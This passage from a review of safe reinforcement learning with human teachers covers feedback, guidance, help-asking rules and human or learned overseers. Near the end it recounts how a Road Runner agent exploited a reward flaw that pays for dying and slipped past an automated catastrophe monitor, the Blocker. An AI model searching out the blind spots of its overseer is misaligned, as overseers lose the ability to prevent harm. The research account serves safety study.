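Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a second kind of message. Right-clicking an object now drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Players still sent feedback with the left button, but could no longer attach it to objects.

In the altered algorithm, Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player marks an object during the pause, the robot chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. Otherwise, it chooses as usual. After the action, it waits for feedback and updates its table as before.

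The effect of this depends on the situation. When Sophie faces a full shelf with empty hands, it can pick up any of five objects or turn either way, which makes seven possible actions. Marking the bowl leaves only one, so it amounts to an instruction.

Thomaz tested the new version twice. In the first test, she acted as the single expert trainer and taught 20 agents a shortened task that left out the stirring. She gave all of them feedback after every action, and gave 10 of them guidance at every opportunity as well. In the second test, 11 ordinary players used feedback and guidance on the full task, and Thomaz compared them with 17 earlier players who had used feedback only.

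| Average per session | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.52 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 152 | 93 |
| Failed trials | 18.89 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Failures per trial (calculated from the averages) | 66% | 81% | 69% | 51% |
| Failures per 100 actions (calculated from the averages) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

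Guidance clearly shortened training. It also kept the robot in a smaller part of the kitchen, since the guided players' agents visited about half as many different states as the other players' agents.

Thomaz did not assign players to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison between them. She recruited the guiding players later, so they may have differed from the earlier group in skill or patience. The game also differed, because the earlier players could attach rewards to objects. In that study, 15 of the 18 people used this option at least once in a way that the program misread, so part of the improvement may have come from removing a confusing option. The expert's test used the same person throughout, but she had designed the system and knew what result she hoped to find.

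### Fewer disasters, but not safer actions

Thomaz reports the number of failures but not their rate. The two calculated rows of the table show that ordinary players' agents failed fewer times in total but more often per trial and per action. Their failures fell by 38 per cent while their actions fell by 55 per cent, so the drop in failures came from shorter training. With the expert, the robot failed less often on both measures.

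The failure rate was higher with guidance partly because players decided for themselves when Sophie was ready, and guided players stopped sooner. Players who used only feedback had about 10 trials that did not end in disaster, against about 3 for those who used guidance. The extra trials came late and mostly succeeded, which lowered the feedback-only group's failure rate. Stopping early doesn't fully explain why guided players had fewer failures, because they also had 41 per cent fewer before their first success. Guidance helped them reach a cake sooner, but these figures give no evidence that it made the robot's individual actions less dangerous.

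The design of the guidance channel may explain this. Players could mark an object but not a location, so they could not direct Sophie away from the oven. They also could not mark something to avoid. The robot has to go to the oven to finish the cake, so a player who guides it efficiently through the recipe brings it sooner to where disasters happen. A guidance channel meant for safety would need to let people mark places to avoid.

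The lower count still benefits a robot that can break, but a designer should not expect this benefit if the robot has to explore for a fixed length of time.

### Turning back when the teacher disapproves

Changing how the robot responds to criticism gave better evidence of safety. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that "good" means the agent's last action was right, while "bad" means it was wrong and the agent should now do something about it.

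In the "undo" version of the game, Sophie first updates its table as usual. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action has an opposite, the robot then takes that opposite action. For example, it turns left after a right turn and puts down whatever it has just picked up. It cannot reverse the use of one object on another, such as pouring flour into a bowl.

The undo behaviour helps when Sophie, the robot, is standing at the oven with the eggs. If the oven is empty, the robot can turn left, turn right or put the eggs in, so with no preference among these actions it has a one in three chance of a disaster. In the ordinary version, a player who disapproves of the turn towards the oven lowers the value of that turn for future attempts, but the robot still makes its risky choice now. In the undo version, the robot responds to the disapproval by turning back before it can put the eggs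 in.

Thomaz tested this online with 97 people. The website randomly assigned each person to a version of the game. The task was shorter, with only flour, eggs and a tray.

| Average per session | Ordinary version | Undo version |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 |
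| Failures per 100 actions (calculated from the averages) | 2.7 | 1.9 |

With undo, failures fell by 37 per cent. The total number of actions fell by 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so the failure rate per action fell by about 28 per cent. Unlike guidance for ordinary players, undo reduced both the number of failures and the rate per action.

In both versions, about nine in ten failures came before the first success. In the undo version, the agent failed about 2.3 times per 100 actions before the first cake and 0.8 times afterwards. A teacher who wanted to protect a real robot would have to do most of the protecting at the start, before either of them has had much practice.

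The undo rule requires the designer to specify which action reverses which. It also assumes that going back is safe. This is usually true in a kitchen, or beside a staircase if the robot has not yet stepped off. But a car that changes lanes, hears "bad" and immediately swerves back could hit whatever has moved into the space it just left.

Thomaz programmed Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, to interpret criticism differently. If the person said "not quite" after Leonardo finished a task attempt, the robot waited to be led through the remaining steps instead of going back. It then treated the corrected run as a new example. Waiting is better when the next step is hard to guess and the robot can safely stand still. Thomaz expects a learning agent to need both responses, but her experiments don't test how it could tell which one a teacher wants.

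### Showing the teacher where the agent is unsure

A teacher can time a warning better if they can see the robot's next move coming. Thomaz therefore changed the game so that Sophie, the robot, looks at objects before acting. Sophie finds all the actions whose Q-values are close to the highest and looks for one second at the object each action involves. This takes up to four seconds when four actions are equally good, but Sophie acts quickly when one action is clearly best.

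Players adjusted their guidance to this behaviour. The table shows the share of guidance messages that players sent when Sophie had few good options and when it had many. The two categories overlap because both include the moments when Sophie had exactly three good options.

| Share of guidance messages sent when the robot had | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three good options or fewer | 85% | 79% |
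| Three good options or more | 36% | 48% |

When the robot, Sophie, used gaze, players gave more guidance if it was undecided and less if it was not, and both differences were statistically significant. However, with gaze Sophie also paused longer when it had more options, whereas without gaze it always paused for the same time. Some of the extra guidance may have come from players having longer to click. This may not matter to a designer, since slowing down when uncertain is useful in itself.

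Thomaz found a similar effect with Leonardo. She asked 21 people to teach the robot the names of three buttons and then have it switch them all on. For some of them, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged when confused, while for the others it showed none of this unless they asked. In the 18 sessions she analysed, people who could see these signs checked what the robot had learned an average of 1.4 times by asking it to point to a button, compared with 6.9 times for the others. Seeing where Leonardo was looking also let people prevent mistakes. If someone pointed at the blue button and saw Leonardo still looking at the red one, they quickly named the red one instead.

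This kind of signal is seriously limited as a safety measure because Sophie's gaze shows how many actions look about equally good, not whether the robot lacks experience or is in danger. If the player has praised a bad habit, one action looks clearly best to the robot, and it acts quickly without looking around, which leaves the teacher little time to stop it.

### What disasters in a game can show

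The kitchen experiments are useful for comparing ways of teaching. The two online studies used random assignment, ordinary people as teachers and a computer record of every action. They show that people can use a guidance channel that matches how they want to teach, and that changing how the program responds to the same kind of feedback can prevent more disasters.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could train a fragile robot this way. Sessions with the undo version still averaged 4.37 disasters. As a rough estimate, if each action before the first success independently carried the average risk for that period, an agent would have about a 2 per cent chance of baking its first cake without a disaster in the undo version, and about 0.15 per cent in the ordinary one. That is a large relative improvement, but if the first disaster had been final, nearly every robot would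 still have been lost before its first success.

The players also had little reason to be careful. They were told that the game would clean up after a disaster and that Sophie would start again. Laboratory players earned up to 10 dollars extra depending on how quickly and well the robot learned, and online players entered a prize draw. Nobody lost money because of a disaster during training. If the oven were real, people might watch more closely and criticise sooner, or they might freeze or forbid everything, and then the robot would learn nothing. We can't tell which from a game with a reset.

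### Feedback as a label on recent actions

In TAMER, a method developed by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, the agent treats each message of feedback as a direct label on what it has just done, not as reward. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that a teacher already considers the long-term results of an action when judging it, so the agent doesn't need to work them out from feedback. For example, someone may criticise a move in checkers because it will lose the game ten moves later.

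A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the teacher would give for action *a* in state *s*. At each step it takes the action with the highest prediction. If the teacher responds, the agent corrects its prediction by the difference between the actual and predicted feedback; otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. It ignores any reward from the environment.

Sophie and a TAMER agent behave differently when a teacher is generous with praise. Suppose a player gives Sophie a reward of 0.5 every time it picks up the flour. With γ = 0.75 and a penalty of 0.04 per step, repeatedly picking up the flour and putting it back is worth about 0.98, while a cake that needs ten more moves is worth less than 0.08. The loop is therefore the better plan as long as the praise continues. A TAMER agent never puts the flour down in order to earn praise for picking it up again.

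Because people take time to react, TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. If the agent acts every half second, the distribution that Knox and colleagues illustrate assigns about 53 per cent of the credit or blame to the last half second, 34 per cent to the half second before, and the rest to earlier moments.

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris. After three games, agents trained by people cleared about 66 lines per game. Several programs that learned alone cleared practically none in their first 100 games, but the best of them reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Teaching therefore avoided many failed games, but the taught agents' best performance was much lower.

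With TAMER, a teacher can label the first step towards the stairs as bad, and the robot can learn from the label without ever having fallen. This is an advantage for safety, but the robot learns only from the teacher's reactions. If the teacher looks away as it passes the edge, or no one comments when it falls, its predictions don't change. Knox and colleagues also remark that trainers tend to have a range of behaviour they consider good enough, which may widen when they get bored. A teacher's disapproval can therefore become a less reliable sign of danger during training.

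### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found a more systematic shift in feedback when they asked people online to train a simulated dog to walk to a goal. Everyone eventually saw the dog behave in the same mediocre way, but some had first seen it do better and others had seen it do worse. Those who had seen it improve gave more positive feedback for the same behaviour, apparently because they were judging the dog against its own past performance.

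A quantity called the *advantage* behaves in this way. It is the difference between Q(s, a), the return from taking action *a* once and then going back to the current policy, and V(s), the value of the state under that policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the dog's usual behaviour is worth 5, an action worth 7 has an advantage of +2. Once its usual behaviour is worth 9, the same action has an advantage of −2. The teacher's changing reactions are therefore consistent, but a program that expects a fixed label for each action would treat them as contradictory. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback, without storing a permanent score for the action.

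This improves learning but makes feedback harder to use as a warning. Suppose a robot usually passes 10 centimetres from the edge of the stairs, and today it passes at 30. A teacher may well say "good", even though a safe distance would be a metre. COACH can correctly use this praise to move the robot's behaviour in the right direction, but a safety monitor that treated this praise as evidence that 30 centimetres is safe would be wrong.

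If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, Q(s, a) equals V(s) and the advantage is zero, however dangerous the action is. Teachers who judge an action by comparing it with the agent's usual behavior may therefore stop reacting to a risk the agent takes every day. Their silence then means only that the agent has done what it usually does, so a designer who needs an absolute limit has to ask for it separately.

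### Reasonable teachers who score the same failure differently

All the studies so far raise doubts about what one teacher means, but different teachers may also mean different things. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score the same series of choices by a robot, each from 1 to 10. The robot was playing Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that are all the same or all different on each of four features. It followed a fixed script and did not learn during the session, so any differences in the scores came from the people.

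People scored successful attempts similarly, giving them an average of 9.87. Failures averaged 4.20, but their scores varied widely. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores using two measures of how close an attempt was to correct: the number of chosen cards that belonged to the correct answer, and the number of features on which the chosen cards obeyed the rules. The formulas fitted well. Nine people clearly used only the first measure, seven used only the second, and 20 used both.

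Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated attempts on smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the right answer 62.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3.2 to 100 per cent. Choosing three of eight cards at random succeeds about 1.8 per cent of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing, even though its teacher was consistent and had a sensible idea of the task. The teachers' familiarity with machine learning, with AI in general or with the game made no significant difference.

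This may be because one measure is easier to learn than the other. The program can check the rules by looking only at the three chosen cards, but it has to solve the whole board to know how many of them belong to the correct answer. Georgiou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results come from simulated scores in one card game, so the size of the effect may differ in other tasks.

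These people agreed about successes but differed about failures, which is a problem for safety because a safety signal has to be accurate about failures. Suppose a robot skirts the top of the stairs and stops just short of the dock. One teacher may give it 8 because it nearly arrived, and another may give it 2 because it nearly fell. Both would give full marks to a safe run along the corridor, so they would appear to be teaching the same task. The robot cannot tell from a single number which failure the teacher had in mind. Asking about danger separately from progress would remove that ambiguity, though teachers might still disagree about how dangerous the edge was.

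Another approach is to train the teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance from an algorithm designed to bring their teaching closer to an expert's. Some research on human teachers has little to do with safety. Tarakli (2026) studied robots that children teach by reinforcement learning, and argues that a robot that adapts to its lessons also improves the children's learning.

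## Simulations in which the agent decides when to ask for help

The people who taught Sophie had to notice when the robot needed help. Other researchers have made the agent decide this itself. At each step the agent calculates how uncertain it is about the current state *s*, or how risky the state seems, and compares this number, u(s), with a threshold. If u(s) is above the threshold, the teacher chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does. A threshold that is too low wastes the teacher's time on states the agent could have handled, while one that is too high leaves the agent to act alone in states it can't handle. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate u(s). Researchers have tested them mostly in simulators, often with another program as the teacher.

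### Asking when all actions look alike

*On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) describes an early method called Ask for Help, which has two variants. In one, the agent asks the teacher for help at a fixed share of steps, spread evenly over training. In the other, it asks when its highest and lowest Q-values for the current state are close together, which suggests that it can't tell good actions from bad ones. In both variants, the agent carries out the teacher's action as if it had chosen it, and updates its Q-values from the reward that follows.

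García and Fernández point out in their survey that the second variant works poorly in mazes, where neighbouring states are so well connected that all actions have similar values. Suppose the charging dock is 20 moves away and γ = 0.99. The right move is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.26. A wrong move adds two moves to the trip and is worth about 8.10. A robot that asks whenever the gap is below 0.5 would keep asking here forever, even with a perfect table.

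The rule can also let a robot take a dangerous action without asking because, like Sophie's gaze, it depends only on how close the estimates are to each other. For example, an optimistic robot that values the untried step off the edge at 100 and its usual route at 8 takes the step without asking.

### A memory of familiar states

An agent can instead ask for help in states unlike any it has seen. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) describes PI-SRL, an algorithm first published in a journal in 2012. The agent keeps a memory of *cases*, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from that state. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored state by straight-line distance. If that distance is below a threshold θ, the agent treats the new state as known; otherwise, it treats the state as unknown and risky.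 The agent can therefore be cautious about a danger it has never met and nobody has described to it.

The teacher is an automatic controller that performs the task safely but not very well. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states while the teacher is in control.

The agent begins the first stage of training with an empty memory. Whenever it is in an unknown state, the teacher acts, and the agent stores the state and the action as a new case. In known states, the agent copies the action from the nearest case. As in DAgger, the teacher has to cover the states the agent drifts into, but here the teacher takes control in them. In a simulated car-parking task, the agent hit nothing while learning and needed almost no help after 40 to 50 trials.

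In a helicopter simulator, the researchers stored every step of 100 flights by the teacher. The copy of the teacher built from these 600,000 cases crashed continually. When they stored only unfamiliar states, up to a limit of 49,735 cases, the copy flew without crashing.

In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the teacher:

1. In a known state, it takes the nearest case's action plus a little random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
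2. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known one.
3. After the episode, the agent changes its memory only if the total reward was within 5 per cent of the best so far, or better.
4. For each known state it visited, it calculates δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V stands for the stored estimates of return. If δ is positive, the action went better than expected and replaces the old one. The unknown states become new cases, with the teacher's actions.

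When the memory is full, the agent discards the cases it has used least. The designer chooses σ, which controls how boldly the agent explores.

### The price of surpassing the teacher

García and Fernández ran PI-SRL ten times at each setting on four simulated tasks. In the parking task, the teacher earned an average reward of 4.75 per trial. With exploration noise of σ = 0.0009, the agent never hit anything in 500 trials, but it barely improved on the teacher. With σ = 0.09, its average rose to about 6.1 because it found a shorter way round an obstacle, but it collided in about 79 of the 500 trials. Increasing the noise tenfold from there caused more collisions and lowered the reward.

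The helicopter had to hover close to a fixed point in wind for 6,000 steps. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means steadier hovering. Each learning method's average is its total score over 5,000 flights divided by the number of flights.

| Pilot | Average score per flight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,000 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,000 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,100 | A few |
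| Evolutionary method that won a 2009 competition | −14,300 | Many more |

At σ = 0.0009, the agent more than halved the teacher's penalty without a crash. García and Fernández call this performance weak, but it may be the best result in the table for somebody with only one helicopter. A business simulator showed the same pattern, with no bankruptcies at low noise and the highest profits at a noise level that caused some bankruptcies.

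Whether learning makes the agent safer over time depends on how close the most rewarding behavior is to failure. In the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent earned most when the pole was upright, far from the angle that counted as a failure. With σ set for the best reward, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000. In the parking task, however, better routes initially took the car closer to the obstacle.

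García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. On a real machine, an operator following this advice may learn that σ is too high only after it has caused too much damage. Avoiding failures also depends on conditions staying the same. When they tripled the random error in the car's steering, the copy of the teacher that had parked without collisions hit the wall repeatedly, even with σ = 0.

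The distance threshold, like local generalisation in the proofs of Plaut and colleagues, works badly near a staircase. Since θ is about the length of one step, a position just over the edge can count as known if the teacher has walked along the top of the stairs. García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent will often explore into danger if the border of the known region is also the border of the dangerous region.

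### Asking before the last moment

PI-SRL also hands control to the teacher abruptly. The agent relies on its own noisy actions until it crosses the threshold, and only then does the teacher take over. By then a robot may already be rolling too fast for even a perfect teacher to stop it.

García and Fernández introduced a gradual version in 2013. In the full account, García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it PR-SRL. The agent now hands over with a probability that grows with the distance *d* to the nearest case:

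P(teacher acts) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = k(d/θ − 1) + 1.

(The printed formula has the opposite sign before the final 1, but this version matches the paper's description and results.) *k* sets how sharply the probability rises. With k = 6, the teacher acts 0.7 per cent of the time when the agent is at a stored state, 12 per cent halfway to the threshold, 73 per cent at the threshold and 98 per cent at one and a half times that distance. With k = 1, the teacher acts half the time even at a stored state. A very large *k* makes the switch abrupt again.

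The final 1 in the formula shifts the curve so that the agent asks earlier. Without it, at k = 12, the agent acted alone in about 122 unknown states per flight. The shift reduced this to about 47 but raised unnecessary handovers in known states from about 483 to 739.

With the shift and k = 6, the agent had no helicopter crashes and no bankruptcies, and it earned about as much as PI-SRL at its best setting. Failures reappeared at k = 12. This is the strongest safety result in this group of experiments, but it is based on only ten runs per task. Even if one training run in four contained a crash, a set of ten runs would have none about 6 per cent of the time. The result also requires a safe teacher. When the researchers used a controller that sometimes crashed, PR-SRL had fewer crashes than PI-SRL but still had some.

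These agents ask for far more help than a person could give. PI-SRL met about 667 unknown states per flight, so 5,000 flights required over three million actions from the teacher. A person taking ten seconds per action would need more than 9,000 hours. García and Fernández say a teacher might face a query every few seconds for hours, so they use automatic controllers.

An agent can also ask for help earlier by checking the action it is about to take. In a method by Geramifard and colleagues, described in García and Fernández's survey, the agent predicts whether its proposed action would lead to a catastrophe and, if so, takes the teacher's action instead. This could stop a robot that is in a familiar place but about to make a bad move. However, someone has to specify which states are forbidden, and the agent needs at least a partial model of its surroundings.

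### Agents that ask but only imitate

In Ask for Help, PI-SRL and PR-SRL, the agent learns from reward, so it can become better than its teacher. Several later methods use the same kind of trigger for asking for help, but their agents only imitate the teacher.

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a method from 2009 in which the agent pauses and requests a demonstration if the current state is unfamiliar, meaning too far from every demonstrated state. The default threshold is three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. The agent also asks if its classifier, the program that chooses an action for each state, has low confidence in its choice. This second test is meant to catch ambiguous states, for example where the teacher turned left once and right another time in what looks to the agent like the same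 place.

In a simulated driving task, the agent needed fewer demonstrations if it chose when to receive them than if the human teacher chose. It still made mistakes, and it performed best when the teacher could also correct them afterwards. The method assumes that the agent can safely stop and wait for the teacher. While it waits, it keeps checking its sensors so that it can attach the teacher's answer to the latest state.

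SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second program, the *safety policy*, to decide when the agent should hand over control to the teacher. The safety policy decides without consulting the teacher, which saves queries. In simulated driving, SafeDAgger queried the teacher less than DAgger did and trained the agent more efficiently. The paper says that an agent can learn this way without any catastrophic experience, but that the teacher's skill limits the result. It leaves further improvement by reinforcement learning to future work. The safety policy is itself learned, so it could also make mistakes in situations unlike its training data.

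*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) measures doubt by training several neural networks on the same task and comparing their proposed actions. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses this method as its baseline, explains that the agent may act only if the average of the proposals is close enough to the teacher's action and their standard deviation is small enough.

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of −2, 0, 0, 1 and 1 degrees. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.1 degrees. In another place they propose −20, −10, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, which also average 0 but have a standard deviation of about 13. If the teacher would steer straight ahead in both places, the first test would let the agent act in both. In the second place, though, the agent's agreement with the teacher is probably luck, and the second test would stop it from acting because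 the proposals vary too much. Menda and colleagues report that their method was safer and learned better than other DAgger variants and ordinary imitation on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot.

EnsembleDAgger's first test needs the teacher's action at every step, so the method doesn't reduce the number of answers the teacher has to give. The agent only decides whether to use them. This avoids waiting for a person to react, but it suits an automatic teacher much better than a human one.

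In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot asks for help when a situation is novel or risky, and keeps its requests within a budget. A situation can be risky without being novel, as when a robot follows a demonstrated path along the top of the stairs. The budget makes the teacher's workload predictable, but it could make the robot less safe if the robot meets an unusually dangerous stretch of floor and the budget doesn't increase.

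### How far asking rules fall short

These papers' results are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks and teachers. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test, YRC-Bench. The agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces changed versions, such as bigger mazes, harder game levels or blocks in new colours, and a rule determines at each step whether the agent or an expert program acts. The agent has never worked with the expert before, so the designer has to choose the rule in advance.

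The score is the reward minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. Suppose the expert earns 1 per step over 100 steps and the penalty is 0.4. Using the expert throughout scores 100 − 40 = 60. If the agent needs help at only 30 of those steps and does as well as the expert at the rest, asking only at those 30 steps scores 100 − 12 = 88. Danesh and colleagues average the results over a range of penalties, since users differ in how much they mind asking.

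One study compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three of them. In several, asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods.

To estimate the best possible score, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a rule for when to ask for help on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present. An agent in real use would not have this advantage. Even the best of the other methods in each environment often scored well below this estimate, especially in the video games and the robot-arm tasks.

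Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause. Choosing the threshold with perfect information about the test helped little in most environments, but replacing the simple rules with the neural networks trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The main weakness therefore seems to be the common design in which the agent compares a single number with a threshold.

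A more flexible rule could learn, for instance, that help is most useful just before a junction. But the trained rules in this experiment learned by trial and error on the test tasks, and a robot that learned this way might have to fall down the stairs before it learned to ask for help there. The benchmark also measures reward, so a fatal mistake counts only as lost points.

### Confident errors in unfamiliar places

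An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure gets none when it is confident but wrong. This can easily happen far from its training data. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations in a corridor to steer right when it is left of the centre line. When it is *x* metres left of the line, its classifier gives "right" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). One metre out, at the edge of the demonstrated area, this is 88 per cent. Ten metres out, in a room where there were no demonstrations, it is 99.9999998 per cent. The formula extends the trend from the corridor, so the robot becomes more confident as it moves further from the demonstrated area.

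Chernova and Veloso describe a similar case in which the demonstrated states form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle of the ring, far from every demonstration. This is why their agent checks distance as well as confidence.

For YRC-Bench, Danesh and colleagues trained asking rules on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, the rules did better when they could use the raw observations, such as the picture on the screen, than when they had only the agent's internal features and action probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to do tasks by itself doesn't learn information about its own uncertainty that is both useful and easy to extract. The CoinRun test that Plaut describes also suggests this, since elaborate detectors did no better in it than random asking.

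Measuring novelty directly has not been a reliable remedy. YRC-Bench includes a detector called Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region that contains the familiar inputs, and the agent asks for help when an input falls outside it. Simple rules based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than this detector in 10 of the 19 environments. One difficulty is that a picture can look new without requiring a new action, for example when only the colour of the walls has changed. PI-SRL avoids much of this difficulty because its helicopter state consists of 12 physical quantities, for which straight-line distance is a reasonable measure of similarity.

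An ensemble can miss confident errors too. Networks trained in the same corridor may all extrapolate in the same way to the next room and agree on a wrong action. EnsembleDAgger compares the agent's action with the teacher's, which would catch this error but requires the teacher to provide an action at every step.

Random queries do not depend on the agent's confidence, so they eventually reveal an error that the agent keeps repeating. But they offer little protection against a fatal error. If a robot asks for help at a random 10 per cent of steps and is wrongly certain that it should move off the edge, it will still do so 90 per cent of the time when it gets there.

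Chernova and Veloso leave the remaining errors to the teacher, who watches the agent and demonstrates the right action after seeing a wrong one. This corrects mistakes the agent would never have asked about, but only after it has made them.

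## Simulations in which a person steps in

A teacher who can override the agent's controls may be able to stop a wrong action before it happens, even when the agent is confident and would not have asked for help. In an early version of this approach, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a human teacher watch a reinforcement learner and supply an action whenever the teacher thought it necessary. The agent no longer has to recognise danger, but the teacher has to watch constantly and react in time to prevent harm.

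### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent protected by a human overseer could learn without a single catastrophe, and whether a program could take over the overseer's job. They counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable even at the start of training.

At each step, the person sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The system records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. An image classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate these decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, accepting some false alarms. Once the Blocker does well on recordings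 held back from its training, it replaces the person.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer can usually prevent these at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw play at reduced speed for about 4.5 hours per game. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

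Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1. At that rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

For comparison, other agents received the penalty but nobody blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while learning new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents stopped attempting these actions only when the researchers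 turned off both further learning and the randomness in the agents' choices. An overseer therefore cannot safely stop watching a learning agent just because it has been behaving well.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner has a flaw that rewards dying. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where a mediocre player scores more than on the second. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths stayed rare for most of the first 16 million frames and then rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a new way to die by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not stop it, presumably because this position looked unlike its training images.

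The agent did not have to know anything about the Blocker to do this. It tried many things at random, and its score went up when one of them got past the Blocker. An automatic overseer may therefore do well on recorded data and fail later, since the agent keeps searching for the cases the overseer gets wrong. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. In Pong, where the forbidden zone is easy to see, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

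The Blocker also needs a safe action to substitute. In these games it was enough to use a fixed replacement or let the agent choose again, but neither would get a skidding car back on the road. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes related work in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from demonstrations.

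### The hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

hours of watching = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

In Pong, the overseer's job took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because the untrained agent attempted something forbidden once in every 166 observations. A more careful agent makes the job longer. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it made a forbidden attempt only about once in 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break.

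Harder games would require a person to watch for longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for a year or more. In the shorter conference version, they call a permanent human overseer prohibitively expensive for the algorithms of the time.

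They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, and letting the person take breaks when the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory. But those breaks are safe only if the agent calls the person back for every new danger, and tests on YRC-Bench of rules for when to ask for help give little reason to rely on that.

### Taking the wheel

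In driving, the teacher usually has to do more than block an action, because somebody must steer the car back to safety. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person take control when they see fit and keep it until they hand it back. In the original DAgger, control can switch at random between person and agent at every step. A driver whose steering sometimes has no effect tends to overcorrect, and the agent then learns from those distorted actions. HG-DAgger records only what the person does during a takeover and trains the agent to imitate it.

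On a simulated road with stationary cars, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues also tried HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles. The agent consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed each time the person took over, then averaged the values from the last quarter of the takeovers to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished agent collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state where disagreement was above this threshold as when it started below it. A threshold set this way is a better basis for deciding when the agent should ask for help than one guessed in advance.

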